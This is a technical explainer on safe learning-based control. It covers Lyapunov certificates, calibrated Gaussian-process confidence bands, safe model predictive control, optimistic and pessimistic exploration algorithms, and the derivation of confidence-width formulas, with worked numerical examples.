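Suppose a system has one coordinate, a goal at 0 and v(x) = x². Between −1 and 1, v has Lipschitz constant 2. Let L_f = 1 and τ = 0.05, and let the policy always choose the same action, so L_π = 0. The margin is (2 × 1 × 1 + 2) × 0.05 = 0.20. At the grid point x = 1, v is 1, so U must be below 1 − 0.20 = 0.80. The model predicts a next state of 0.7 with σ = 0.05.

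| β | Band for the next state | U | Below 0.80? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.55 to 0.85 | 0.49 + 2 × 3 × 0.05 = 0.79 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.50 to 0.90 | 0.49 + 2 × 4 × 0.05 = 0.89 | No |

The grid point passes with β = 3 but fails with β = 4, even though the prediction is the same. With β = 4, the learner must collect more data until σ at this point falls below about 0.039.

Now suppose that the true next state is 1.1, eight standard deviations from the prediction. The system moves away from the goal and v rises to 1.21, although the check with β = 3 put it at 0.79 or less. The certificate is false. (A next state of 1.1 also contradicts L_f = 1, because the goal maps to itself and x = 1 is only a distance of 1 away from it. But a next state of exactly 1 respects every Lipschitz constant in the example and makes the certificate false as well, since the system would then stay at 1 forever.)

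A smaller error might do less damage. If the true next state were 0.9, just outside the band for β = 3, v would still fall from 1 to 0.81 at the grid point. But the Lipschitz constant would allow the neighbouring state 0.95 to map to itself, so v might not fall there, and the certificate would no longer be justified for the states around the grid point.

### Changing the policy and trying new actions

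Theorem 2 is about one policy, but a learner is meant to improve its policy. Berkenkamp and colleagues' algorithm searches for the policy and the value of c that give the largest certified set. Their Theorem 3 states that, again with probability at least 1 − δ, this set lies inside the true region of attraction in all rounds simultaneously. The theorem needs the calibration assumption to hold for all u, because the algorithm uses the model to choose the policy.

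The learner also has to try actions that differ from the policy's, or it would learn little. Such an action does not have to lower v, as long as the next state remains in the certified set. Suppose the algorithm has certified all states with v ≤ 1, and the system is at 0.8, where v = 0.64. With β = 3 and σ = 0.05 as before, an action with a predicted next state of 0.8 has U = 0.64 + 0.30 = 0.94, so the learner may try it. If the prediction were 0.85, U would be 1.02, and the learner would have to choose another action. After the experiment, the current policy takes over and brings the system back towards the goal.

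Theorem 4 gives two guarantees for this process with GP models, under stronger assumptions that include a limit on the complexity of the model error and the ability to reach the states where data are needed. The first is that exploratory actions never take the system out of the region of attraction. The second is that after finitely many measurements the learner has explored at least as much as an ideal learner that starts from the same safe set and has estimates of v at the next state accurate to within ε wherever it can safely measure. Only the second guarantee requires the band to shrink.

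Berkenkamp and colleagues tried a practical version on a simulated pendulum with a motor too weak to recover from large angles. The algorithm's prior model had too low a mass and no friction. The optimal policy for this model worked only near the upright position and served as the initial safe policy. The algorithm then trained a small neural network policy. After 50 data points, the certified region had grown well beyond the initial one but still lay inside the true region of attraction, and the pendulum had never fallen.

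The experiment shows that the certificate can be conservative enough to be safe and still be useful. It is less informative about the theorem, because it used β = 2, which is too small for the joint guarantee, and the practical version no longer guarantees full exploration. The pendulum is also easy to cover with a grid because its state is only an angle and a velocity.

### What the other premises contribute

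Even when the band covers the true function, the certificate is guaranteed only if the proof's other premises hold. One of these is Lipschitz continuity, which extends the result from the points the algorithm checks to the points between them. If the Lipschitz constant is set too low, the margin is too small and the algorithm can certify an unsafe state, whereas a constant that is too high only makes the algorithm slower and more cautious, or requires a finer grid.

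The initial safe policy keeps the system safe before there are any data, and the argument also has to rely on its stability close to the goal, where the check can't pass. In the worked example the margin is 0.20, and v can't be negative, so no grid point with v(x) ≤ 0.20 can pass, however good the model is. That excludes every state within about 0.45 of the goal. A grid ten times finer reduces the distance to 0.14, but it needs ten times as many points for each coordinate of the state, or a trillion times as many for a quadrotor with twelve coordinates. Berkenkamp and colleagues account for this in the proof by declaring that the initial safe states satisfy the check from the start. This can't be literally true right next to the goal, where v at the next state would have to be negative, so the declaration is a stand-in for what the initial policy already guarantees there.

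Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest designing such a policy with the prior model, since most models are accurate near the goal. Wendl and colleagues point to cautious policies trained on recorded data, demonstrations or simulators. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) also requires a known safe set at the start. It suggests sampling several possible dynamics from the model and finding one Lyapunov function that works for all of them, which would make the starting point depend on the calibration assumption as well.

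The premise about sub-Gaussian measurement noise supports only the band. The dynamics that Berkenkamp and colleagues certify have no noise. A system with random disturbances at every step would never settle at the goal, so it could not be stable in their sense. In his thesis, Berkenkamp learns from noisy transitions but still certifies the noise-free system. For a drone in gusty air, the certificate describes where the drone would go if the wind stopped. The thesis also gives a bound on the noise that holds at all time steps and grows slowly with time. A proof can combine this bound with the band by adding their failure probabilities.

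A poor Lyapunov function, by contrast, does not harm safety. If v has the basic properties but suits the system badly, grid points fail the check and the certified region stays small. A band that is too wide has the same effect. The dangerous mistakes are Lipschitz constants that are too low and bands that are too narrow, because they make the check easier to pass.

### Safe methods that do without the assumption

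The calibration assumption is central to methods that promise safety with high probability at every step of learning. It is not central to safe reinforcement learning as a whole. *Constrained policy optimisation*, for example, improves a policy directly from experience and needs no model of the dynamics. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that its safety guarantees hold in expectation. In the notation of Brunke and colleagues, a constraint of this type reads

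E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c_{N−1}] ≤ d

where c_k is the cost of unsafe behaviour at step k of a trial with N steps, and d is the permitted average. Suppose a crash costs 1 and d = 0.01. Over 1,000 training trials, the constraint allows ten crashes on average. A calibrated model with δ = 1% and a valid safety proof would give a 99% chance of no crash in the entire run. Brunke and colleagues put such limits in the lowest of their three levels of safety, alongside penalties.

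Other methods guarantee only that the policy is safe once learning has converged. That is enough if training happens entirely in a simulator, but not if a physical robot must stay safe while it learns. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* says that most work on constrained problems of this kind has one of these two limitations, but it also mentions recent methods that satisfy the constraints throughout learning. Avoiding violations during training therefore doesn't always require a calibrated dynamics model. However, these methods normally still limit only the expected cost, so an individual trial can be unsafe.

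An average is the right target for many purposes. A delivery company may care about the average energy use of its robots, and falls are acceptable when a walking robot trains on a soft mat. The stronger guarantee is for cases where even one failure is unacceptable.

A stronger guarantee is possible without a learned band, but the knowledge then has to come from another source. Berkenkamp mentions human supervision and backup policies that work in every state, and remarks that such strategies often solve the problem by assumption. Robust control, which Brunke and colleagues also review, needs no data and no β, but the real system still has to lie within a bound that the engineer sets beforehand. This is the same kind of assumption that Yang and colleagues make, except that the bound does not shrink as the robot learns.

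## Planning many steps ahead inside the band

The Lyapunov check of Berkenkamp and colleagues has to cover a whole region of states with a grid, which takes too much computation when the state has many coordinates. A planner needs to check only the states that its current plan might pass through. But it has to predict several steps ahead, and small errors add up over those steps, while the calibration assumption bounds the error of only a single step.

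### How one-step errors grow

Suppose a controller plans with a learned model and then runs the plan on a noise-free system. Let e_k be the distance between the planned state and the true state after k steps. Suppose also that the model's prediction is never off by more than w at any planned state, and let L be the Lipschitz constant of the true system under the controller's policy. Then

e_{k+1} ≤ w + L · e_k

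The term w is the new error in the latest prediction. The term L · e_k is the old error, which the true system can stretch by up to a factor of L in each step. The plan starts from the true state, so e_0 = 0. Applying the inequality repeatedly gives e_1 ≤ w, then e_2 ≤ w(1 + L), and in general

e_k ≤ w(1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1))

With w = 0.05, L = 1.2 and k = 10, the sum in brackets is about 26 and the error radius is about 1.3. In metres, a model that is accurate to 5 centimetres per step is accurate only to 1.3 metres after ten steps. The outcome depends heavily on L:

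| L | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1.2 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 1.30 | 9.33 |

If L is below 1, the radius never exceeds w/(1 − L), which is 0.25 in the first row. If L is above 1, the radius grows exponentially, so long plans soon become useless.

In *Safe Guaranteed Dynamics Exploration with Probabilistic Models*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) use the same sum and add the largest possible noise to w. Their w is the full width of the band, 2βσ, because their plan may follow any function inside the band and the true function could lie at the opposite edge. A plan that follows the model's mean needs only the half-width, βσ.

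### One good event for every step

The bound δ on the failure probability is the same for ten predictions in a row as for one, because the good event covers every state of the plan and of all later plans. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018) use this in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* to prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true state stays inside their predicted sets at all time steps jointly. Prajapat and colleagues split δ among the coordinates of the state, because they derive a separate bound for each one, but not among the steps of a plan.

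Many controllers offer a weaker guarantee, a *chance constraint*, which limits the probability of a collision at each time step separately. If the risk is 1% per step and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one collision over 50 steps is 39%. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, a 2019 follow-up by Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, contrasts chance constraints with a guarantee that doesn't depend on how long the system runs.

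The joint band also allows for errors that repeat. A model that underestimates friction in one state will probably underestimate it in the next. Suppose L = 1 and each of ten predictions is off by 0.05. If the errors had independent random signs, they would partly cancel, and the total would typically be about 0.16. If they all have the same sign, the total is 0.5, exactly the formula's bound. Koller and colleagues stress that their 2018 method, unlike earlier ones, does not assume independent errors.

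### A plan that always ends somewhere safe

In *model predictive control* (MPC), the controller plans a short sequence of actions, executes only the first, observes the new state and plans again. Koller and colleagues turn this into a safe learning method called SafeMPC. Their model consists of a known physics part and a GP for the unknown error. Instead of single states, the method predicts ellipsoids that contain every state the system could be in:

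1. It starts from the current state, which it knows exactly.
2. It moves the current ellipsoid through a linear approximation of the physics part.
3. It adds a margin for the band's half-width βσ, for the error of the linear approximation, and for how much the unknown part can vary within the ellipsoid.
4. It encloses the result in a new ellipsoid and returns to step 2.

Each step rounds up, so the ellipsoids may be too large but never too small, provided the band and the Lipschitz constants are right. Step 3 evaluates the band only at the ellipsoid's centre and uses a Lipschitz constant to cover the rest of the ellipsoid. The later paper by Koller and colleagues therefore assumes calibration only at a finite number of inputs per plan. This relaxes the assumption less than it seems to, because the planner chooses those inputs after seeing the data.

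With a fixed sequence of actions, the ellipsoids quickly become very large. SafeMPC therefore also plans corrections that push the true state back toward the centre of its ellipsoid, in proportion to its deviation. In the table above, good corrections move the system from a row with L above 1 to a row with L below 1.

A valid plan must keep every ellipsoid within the permitted states and every action within its limits. Its last ellipsoid must also lie inside a *terminal safe set*, where a known backup controller can keep the system safe forever. For a car, this could be the set of states in which it drives slowly near the centre of its lane.

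If the optimiser fails to find a valid plan at the next time step, the controller carries on with the rest of the previous plan and then hands over to the backup controller. After the first action of a four-step plan, for example, three actions remain, and they still lead into the terminal safe set. By induction, the probability that the controller has a safe plan throughout its operation is at least 1 − δ. The engineer has to supply the backup controller and its safe set, which Koller and colleagues concede are difficult to find for general systems.

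The growth of the error radius limited how far ahead SafeMPC could usefully plan. In the 2018 experiment, it explored a simulated pendulum, starting from 25 measurements. With a one-step plan, the pendulum could not get far from the safe set. Four-step plans gathered the most information. With five steps, the uncertainty about the final state was so large that SafeMPC explored too cautiously.

In the 2019 paper, the task was to move a cart along a rail while balancing a pole on it, and to stop just short of the end of the rail. The comparison method used chance constraints and had neither a terminal safe set nor a fallback plan. It failed in 87.5% of runs when it planned 5 steps ahead, 10.4% with 10 steps and 18.7% with 15. SafeMPC never failed. Its final cost was much higher than the comparison method's when it planned its task performance 5 or 10 steps ahead, but with 15 steps the costs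 were close, at 163 and 153.

SafeMPC had no failures in the 48 runs of each setting (eight episodes, repeated six times), which is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%. Both papers also fixed β at 2 because the theoretical value can be conservative, so the theorem doesn't cover these runs. Koller and colleagues attribute the other method's failures to short-sighted planning at 5 steps and the missing fallback plan at 15, so the experiment is better evidence for the terminal safe set and the fallback plan than for the band. The backup controller was also unusually good because its design used the true dynamics.

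A *safety filter* is simpler to add to an existing system. Any learning algorithm proposes an action, and the filter changes it only if it fails a safety check. In a confidence-based filter, this check uses the learned band. As and colleagues point out that filters work with off-the-shelf algorithms but can lead to arbitrarily bad exploration. In their later paper, Koller and colleagues illustrate this with a system that starts at 0 and can move by −1, 0 or +1. The state −1 earns a reward of 2 but is forbidden, while the state +1 earns 1 and is safe. The learner proposes −1, and the filter replaces this with the nearest safe action, which is to stay at 0. This repeats forever, so the system never reaches +1. SafeMPC avoids the problem by optimising a long plan for performance together with a short plan for safety, and requiring both to start with the same action.

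### Optimism for reward

To stay safe, a planner assumes the worst function inside the band, but for reward it often helps to assume the best one. Trying a promising option then either earns the learner the reward or provides data that correct the model.

Finding the best function in the band is intractable in general, because the planner would have to search over functions as well as policies. Curi and colleagues avoid this search in their algorithm H-UCRL with an extra control input η. Every function inside the band has the form

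f̃(x, u) = μ(x, u) + β · σ(x, u) · η(x, u)

with each coordinate of η between −1 and 1. Setting η = 0 gives the model's mean, and η = 1 gives the upper edge of the band. In simulation, the planner chooses η at every step just as it chooses the action u, so an ordinary planning algorithm can solve the problem. Suppose the model predicts a next position of 2.5 with βσ = 0.2. The planner can then pick any position from 2.3 to 2.7. If the reward lies to the right, it picks 2.7 and asks the model what happens from there. On the real system, the controller executes only u.

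H-UCRL plans many steps ahead using only one-step bands, so it does not need calibrated predictions of where the system will be after ten steps. On the good event, some choice of η gives the true function, so the planner could generate the true trajectory of any policy. The optimistic value of a policy is therefore at least its true value. This argument requires the one-step bands to contain the true function at every state that an imagined trajectory might reach, including states where nobody has collected data. One-step calibration on held-out data from past runs does not establish that.

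Optimism leads to a bound on *regret*, which is the reward lost compared with the best policy, added up over all episodes. Let V_t be the optimistic value of the policy chosen in episode t. On the good event,

true value of the best policy ≤ V_t

so the loss in that episode is at most V_t minus the true value of the chosen policy. This gap can be large only if the model is uncertain along the path that the policy is about to take, and then the episode produces useful data. For GP models, Curi and colleagues prove that regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode goes to zero.

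### Adding pessimism for safety

*ActSafe*, the algorithm of As and colleagues, makes optimistic assumptions about what it can learn and pessimistic ones about safety. Like constrained policy optimisation, it limits only the expected total cost of an episode, which must stay within a budget d.

ActSafe starts with a set of policies that are known to be safe. It adds a new policy π if the set contains a policy π' with

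(worst expected cost of π' inside the band) + D(π, π') ≤ d

This is SafeOpt's rule with policies in place of inputs. The term D(π, π') limits how much the expected cost can change between the two policies. For a fixed number of episodes, the algorithm runs whichever safe policy is expected to visit the most uncertain states, then switches to maximising reward. For GP models, As and colleagues prove that every policy the algorithm runs satisfies the constraint and that it finds a near-optimal policy after finitely many episodes.

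The rule for adding policies is very strict. Suppose episodes last 100 steps, the cost is at most 1 per step, the dynamics have a Lipschitz constant of 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. If two policies' actions differ by 0.001 in every state, the formula gives a D of about 100, which is the highest possible total cost of an episode. To keep D at 1, the actions can differ by only about 0.00001.

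As and colleagues tested ActSafe with a GP, and also in a practical variant for tasks with camera images, which replaces the GP with a neural world model such as Dreamer. On these harder benchmarks, they report significantly fewer constraint violations than other methods. This result is useful but weaker than the theorem, which guarantees no violations on the good event but covers the neural version only if the network is calibrated.

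A learner that spends many episodes only reducing uncertainty may collect little reward during them. SOOPER, Wendl and colleagues' learner with the conservative backup policy, has no separate exploration stage. Before each action, it adds up the cost so far, the predicted cost of taking the action and then following the backup policy, and a penalty for model uncertainty. It discounts later costs by a factor of γ per step. If the total is below the budget, the learner takes the action. Otherwise, it switches to the backup policy. With a budget of 10, a cost so far of 4, a predicted cost of 3 and a penalty of 2, the total is 9, so the learner takes the action. A penalty of 4 would raise the total to 11 and trigger the backup policy.

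The penalty saves the algorithm from having to search for the worst function in the band. In the safety theorem, its weight is

C · γ/(1 − γ) · (1 + √d_S) · β / σ_noise

where C bounds the cost per step and the kernel, d_S is the number of state coordinates and σ_noise is the standard deviation of the noise. With C = 1, γ = 0.99, four coordinates, β = 3 and σ_noise = 0.1, the weight is about 8,900. A model uncertainty of only 0.001 then adds about 9 to the predicted cost of a step whose real cost is at most 1. At that weight, the backup policy would be in charge most of the time until the model is extremely accurate.

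SOOPER trains its new policy in simulation. A simulated run ends as soon as the real learner would have switched to the backup policy, and the new policy then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the backup policy would collect from there. The new policy therefore learns to avoid the switch wherever it can earn more reward on its own. A bonus for visiting uncertain states encourages exploration. Wendl and colleagues prove two theorems that assume a well-calibrated model. The first shows that the constraint holds in every episode with probability at least 1 − δ. The second bounds the regret after N episodes by √N times a factor that depends on how hard f is for a GP to learn.

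In their experiments, Wendl and colleagues replaced the GP with an ensemble of neural networks and used the networks' disagreement as σ. They trained backup policies for five tasks under slightly wrong dynamics, then let SOOPER continue learning under the true dynamics. SOOPER kept the measured cost within the limit throughout training on all five tasks. They also trained it on a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres while making 60 decisions per second. Across five repetitions, SOOPER obtained roughly twice the reward of the backup policy and stayed within the cost limit.

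The hardware result is impressive, but a conservative backup policy can keep the cost low even when the band is wrong. The costs measured in the simulated tasks were also averages over batches of 128 trajectories.

### Learning from a single run

ActSafe and SOOPER reset the system after each episode, which is often impossible outside a laboratory. Prajapat and colleagues study a learner that must learn from one uninterrupted run. Like SafeMPC, it considers only plans that satisfy all constraints and return to a safe set under every function in the band. Among these, it looks for one that leads, under at least one function in the band, to a state where the model's uncertainty is high.

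The learner gets useful data even if the true system does not follow the optimistic plan. Suppose the goal is to take measurements at states where the band is at least 0.05 wide. As before, L = 1.2, the plan has ten steps and there is no noise. If the band were narrower than 0.05 at every state the system visited, the system would stay within 1.3 of the plan. (This version of the bound also requires the plan's function to have Lipschitz constant 1.2.) Let the width of the band change by at most 0.1 per unit of distance. If the plan passes through a state where the band is 0.18 wide, the width at the corresponding true state would then be at least 0.18 − 0.1 × 1.3 = 0.05. This is a contradiction, so the band must be at least 0.05 wide at one or more of the visited states. Either the system gets close to the uncertain state in the plan, or it strays from the plan, which requires passing through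 some other uncertain state.

The algorithm stops when no safe plan reaches a state that is uncertain enough. Prajapat and colleagues prove that this happens after finitely many rounds, and that the learner stays safe throughout with probability at least 1 − δ. By then the learner can certify essentially every policy that is safe by a small margin, as long as it could reach that policy through a continuous series of safe policies. Noise sets a lower limit on this margin.

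A second version of the algorithm learns the dynamics only as accurately as the task requires. It ensures that the system could return to the safe set but doesn't make it return, which saves time. Prajapat and colleagues applied it to car racing and to drone flight with aerodynamic effects, and report that it converged quickly to optimal policies without loss of safety. Their proofs use a GP, but they note that any model would work if it has a comparable error bound and its uncertainty shrinks suitably with data.

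### What a wrong band does

If the band is too narrow, the worst case inside it is not the real worst case, and pessimism no longer protects the system. The ten-step plan with w = 0.05 and L = 1.2 keeps 1.3 metres away from a wall. If the true error is 0.06 per step, the radius is 1.56 metres and the system can end up 26 centimetres past the wall, although the band was wrong by only 1 centimetre per step. Replanning helps because the controller observes the true state after every step, but there may be no safe plan left by the time the deviation is visible. The fallback plan can't be relied on either, because it was certified with the same band.

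A band that is too narrow also undermines optimism. Suppose a robot can choose between two routes. It knows from experience that the left one earns 1.0. The right one would earn 1.5, but the overconfident model puts its value at 0.9 at most. The robot therefore takes the left route every time and never collects the data that would correct the model. It loses 0.5 per episode, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes. The bound for H-UCRL doesn't apply because its proof relies on the optimistic value being at least the best true value, which is false here.

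Algorithms that explore for the sake of learning have the same weakness. ActSafe directs exploration toward states with a large σ, so nothing steers it to a region where the model is wrong but σ is small. The algorithm of Prajapat and colleagues could stop and treat the dynamics as known while the model is still wrong in such a region. Ganguly and colleagues need calibration for the same reason.

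Their own algorithm, published in April 2026, treats the other driver in their merging example as an adversary. The agent picks its policy using optimistic estimates of both reward and safety, while the adversary uses pessimistic ones. Because the agent is optimistic about safety, it may well violate constraints early on, whereas a pessimistic learner would commit no violations on the good event. The guarantee is that the total violation grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so violations become rare or small in the long run. The total counts only violations, so very safe episodes can't make up for unsafe ones.

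Choosing a very large β as a precaution also has a drawback, because the regret bound of Ganguly and colleagues contains the factor β^H, where H is the number of steps in an episode. With ten steps, doubling β makes the bound 1,024 times larger. A generous β may therefore make the bound too loose to be useful in practice, although the bound doesn't hold at all if β is too small.

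## When calibration can be proved for Gaussian processes

Proving that a Gaussian process is calibrated requires knowing in advance limits on the noise and on how complex the unknown function is. Together with the data, these limits give an explicit formula for β. Most of these formulas come from research on *bandit problems*, where an algorithm tries to find the best input by repeatedly picking one and observing a noisy reward.

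### A norm for functions

Every kernel k comes with a collection of functions called its *reproducing kernel Hilbert space* (RKHS). The simplest members are weighted sums of kernel functions placed at some centres x₁, …, x_m:

f(x) = α₁ k(x, x₁) + … + α_m k(x, x_m)

The rest are limits of such sums. The *RKHS norm* ‖f‖ measures a function's complexity relative to the kernel. For a finite sum, its square is

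‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

A function that changes sharply has a large norm. Suppose the kernel value between two inputs is 0.8 and k(x, x) = 1 everywhere. A function that equals 1 at both inputs can have a norm as low as 1.05, but one that equals 1 at the first and −1 at the second needs a norm of at least 3.16. A function that rises from 1 to 2.5 between the two inputs needs at least 3.0, and one that rises from 1 to 10 needs at least 15.4. Both of these last two functions matched the single observation in the earlier example, but an assumed bound of B = 5 on the norm excludes the one that rises to 10.

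The name comes from the *reproducing property*. The space has an inner product ⟨·,·⟩, and the value of f at x is the inner product of f with the kernel function centred at x. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then bounds the function everywhere:

|f(x)| = |⟨f, k(·, x)⟩| ≤ ‖f‖ · √k(x, x) ≤ B · √k(x, x)

With B = 2 and k(x, x) = 1, we know without taking any measurements that f stays between −2 and 2. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017) use the same argument in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits* to limit how much f can change between two inputs. For the squared exponential kernel with length-scale ℓ, their inequality implies that B/ℓ is a Lipschitz constant of f, so a norm bound can also supply the Lipschitz constant that many safety proofs need.

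All of this presupposes that the engineer has the right kernel and a valid B, and neither is easy to obtain.

### Error from limited data and error from noise

The GP's mean is a weighted sum of the observations, with weights a(x) = (K + λI)⁻¹ k(x). Each observation is the true value plus noise, yᵢ = f(xᵢ) + εᵢ, so the model's error at x has two parts:

f(x) − μ(x) = [ f(x) − Σ aᵢ(x) f(xᵢ) ] − Σ aᵢ(x) εᵢ

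The part in brackets would remain even if the measurements had no noise. By the reproducing property, it is the inner product of f with the function k(·, x) − Σ aᵢ(x) k(·, xᵢ), so it is at most B times the norm of that function. Multiplying out gives the squared norm:

σ²(x) − λ Σ aᵢ(x)²

This is never more than σ²(x), so the first part of the error is at most B · σ(x). The bound holds at every input and involves no probability. It explains why σ, a Bayesian quantity, appears in a frequentist theorem. Apart from the small correction for λ, σ(x) measures how well kernel functions at the data points can approximate the kernel function at x.

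The second part is the noise. The theorems usually state the sub-Gaussian assumption with a scale R: for every number s, the expected value of exp(sε) is at most exp(s²R²/2). For Gaussian noise, R is the standard deviation. If x and the data points are fixed in advance, the noise part is a weighted sum with known weights, and standard inequalities bound it. But that only covers one input, and a band has to cover all of them. Applying Cauchy–Schwarz a second time separates the input from the noise:

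|Σ aᵢ(x) εᵢ| ≤ (σ(x)/√λ) · N, where N² = εᵀ K (K + λI)⁻¹ ε

N is a single random number for the whole data set and does not depend on x. A bound on N therefore holds for infinitely many inputs at once, without using a grid or splitting δ among them.

### Why data chosen by the learner need a martingale argument

Choosing inputs based on earlier measurements can bias even a simple average. Suppose each measurement error is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A learner measures an input once. If the error is +1, the result looks good and the learner moves on to another input. If it is −1, the learner measures the same input again and averages the two results. The error of the average is then +1 with probability 1/2, 0 with probability 1/4 and −1 with probability 1/4. Its expected value is +0.25, although each measurement error has mean zero.

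The *sum* of the errors has no such bias. It is +1 with probability 1/2, 0 with probability 1/4 and −2 with probability 1/4, so its expected value is 0. The sum is a *martingale*, a process whose expected next value equals its current value, whatever has happened so far. Similarly, a gambler in a fair game can base each stake on earlier results, but the expected profit is still 0. The argument applies to a learner because it chooses each input before the noise is drawn.

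The proof is easiest to follow when all n measurements are at one input with k(x, x) = 1. Then N² = S²/(n + λ), where S is the sum of the errors.

1. By the definition of sub-Gaussian noise, exp(sε − s²R²/2) has an expected value of at most 1 in each round, given the past.
2. The product over n rounds, exp(sS − n s²R²/2), therefore starts at 1 and never drifts upwards on average.
3. The same is true of an average of these products over many values of s. With Gaussian weights of variance 1/(λR²), the average is √(λ/(n + λ)) · exp( S² / (2R²(n + λ)) ).
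4. By Ville's inequality, a non-negative process of this kind has a probability of at most δ of *ever* reaching 1/δ.

Rearranging gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all n together,

N² ≤ R² · [ ln(1 + n/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ) ]

With data at many different inputs, the determinant det(I + K/λ) replaces 1 + n/λ. Statisticians call this kind of result a *self-normalised* inequality, because it divides the sum of the errors by a quantity that depends on the data the learner chose. The word "ever" in step 4 covers every round of learning, so δ does not need to be split over the rounds either.

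### The formulas for β

Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, gave the first bound of this kind. They measured how much a data set can reveal about f by its *information gain*:

½ ln det(I + K/λ)

The *maximum information gain* γ_n is the largest value that any n inputs could produce. For 100 measurements with λ = 1, the information gain is 2.3 if all of them are at the same input, and almost 35 if they are so far apart that each says nothing about the others. For the squared exponential kernel in d dimensions, γ_n grows no faster than (ln n)^(d+1), up to a constant. After n measurements, the scaling factor of Srinivas and colleagues is

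β = √( 2B² + 300 γ_n · ln³((n + 1)/δ) )

The bound requires noise with a known hard limit, and λ must be the square of that limit. The constant 300 and the cubed logarithm make the bound very large in practice.

A much smaller factor follows from Abbasi-Yadkori's doctoral thesis of 2013, although apparently nobody wrote it out for GPs at the time. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* derives it from two results in the thesis and remarks that machine learning researchers have seldom used them. With the determinant as in the martingale argument above, the formula is

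β = B + (R/√λ) · √( ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ) )

Chowdhury and Gopalan proved their own self-normalised inequality in 2017. They thought that averaging over s, as in step 3, would fail for kernels with infinitely many dimensions, and developed a more elaborate "double mixture" to get around this. *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB* (2023) calls theirs perhaps the best-known result of its type. Their scaling factor is

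β = B + R · √( 2(γ_n + 1 + ln(1/δ)) )

The formula requires λ to be 1 or slightly more. It allows any sub-Gaussian noise, and its β is smaller than the β of Srinivas and colleagues by a factor that grows roughly like ln^(3/2) n. But it still contains γ_n, and finding the n inputs that attain γ_n exactly is NP-hard. Srinivas and colleagues show that always measuring where σ is largest achieves at least 63% of γ_n, so dividing the result by 0.63 gives an upper limit on γ_n. Control researchers have mostly skipped this calculation and set β by hand.

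In 2021, Fiedler and colleagues pointed out that a controller needs its band only after the data have arrived. By then the matrix K is known, so their scaling factor uses its determinant directly instead of the worst case over all possible data sets. A computer can therefore evaluate the factor for any kernel, including highly customised ones. The disadvantage is that nobody can tell beforehand how wide the band will be, which matters for a regret bound but not for safety.

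The printed versions of these formulas contain errors. The theorem of Fiedler and colleagues reads

β = B + R · √( ln det(K + λ̄I) + 2 ln(1/δ) ), with λ̄ = max{1, λ}

Their proof has a factor of 1/√λ in front of the noise part, which the theorem omits. The omission only widens the band when λ ≥ 1, but it makes the band narrower than the proof supports when λ < 1. In that case, K inside the determinant should also be divided by λ, because one inequality in the proof holds in the opposite direction. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* gives a version with both corrections, which agrees with Abbasi-Yadkori's for λ ≤ 1. However, when it states Abbasi-Yadkori's own formula, it leaves out a square root on the determinant, which doubles the term ln det(I + K/λ). This error is harmless for safety because it makes the band too wide.

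### A worked example

Let λ = 1, B = 2, R = 0.5, δ = 0.01 and k(x, x) = 1. There are two data points with a kernel value of 0.8 between them, and the query has a kernel value of 0.9 with both. The determinant of I + K is 2² − 0.8² = 3.36, so

β = 2 + 0.5 × √(ln 3.36 + 2 ln 100) = 2 + 0.5 × √(1.21 + 9.21) ≈ 3.6

The variance at the query is 1 − 2 × 0.9²/2.8 ≈ 0.42, so σ ≈ 0.65 and the half-width of the band is 3.6 × 0.65 ≈ 2.3. This is wider than the trivial bound of 2, which requires no data.

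The band is still somewhat useful because its centre moves with the data. If both measurements are 1.5, the mean at the query is 0.96 and the band runs from −1.4 to 3.3. Combining the band with the trivial bound leaves −1.4 to 2, which rules out the values between −2 and −1.4.

Chowdhury and Gopalan's formula gives a β of about 3.8 here. Srinivas and colleagues' formula gives 196, provided the noise never exceeds 1. Fiedler and colleagues note that the bound holds for any λ, whatever the true noise level, but changing λ doesn't help. The half-width is 2.5 at λ = 0.25 and 2.4 at λ = 4. At λ = 0.25, the formula as printed in 2021 would have given 1.7, a third less than the proof supports.

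More data do help. Suppose all measurements are at the query itself, again with λ = 1:

| Measurements | σ | β | Half-width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 3.7 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 3.9 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 4.0 | 0.13 |

β hardly grows, while σ falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of measurements. The usual 99% interval for the average of 100 such measurements would have a half-width of 0.13, so the band is about three times as wide. In return it holds at all inputs and in all rounds, for data that the learner chose itself. Repeating the two original measurements could not bring σ at the query below 0.32.

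### A test with the right kernel

Fiedler and colleagues checked their bound on functions they generated themselves, so the kernel and the norm were exactly right. They drew 50 functions with norm 2 on the interval from −1 to 1. For each function they generated 10,000 data sets, each with 50 random inputs and Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5. They did this for a squared exponential and a Matérn kernel (a common choice for rougher functions) and for four values of δ between 0.1 and 0.0001. The average β ranged from 4.20 to 4.98, and the band contained the function at all 1,000 points of the test grid for every data set.

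The test used λ = 0.5, for which the printed formula gives too small a β. With the missing factor, β would have been at least 5.1 to 6.2. The result still holds, since a wider band would also have contained the functions, but the larger β weakens the claim that rigorous values are about as small as the ones practitioners pick by hand.

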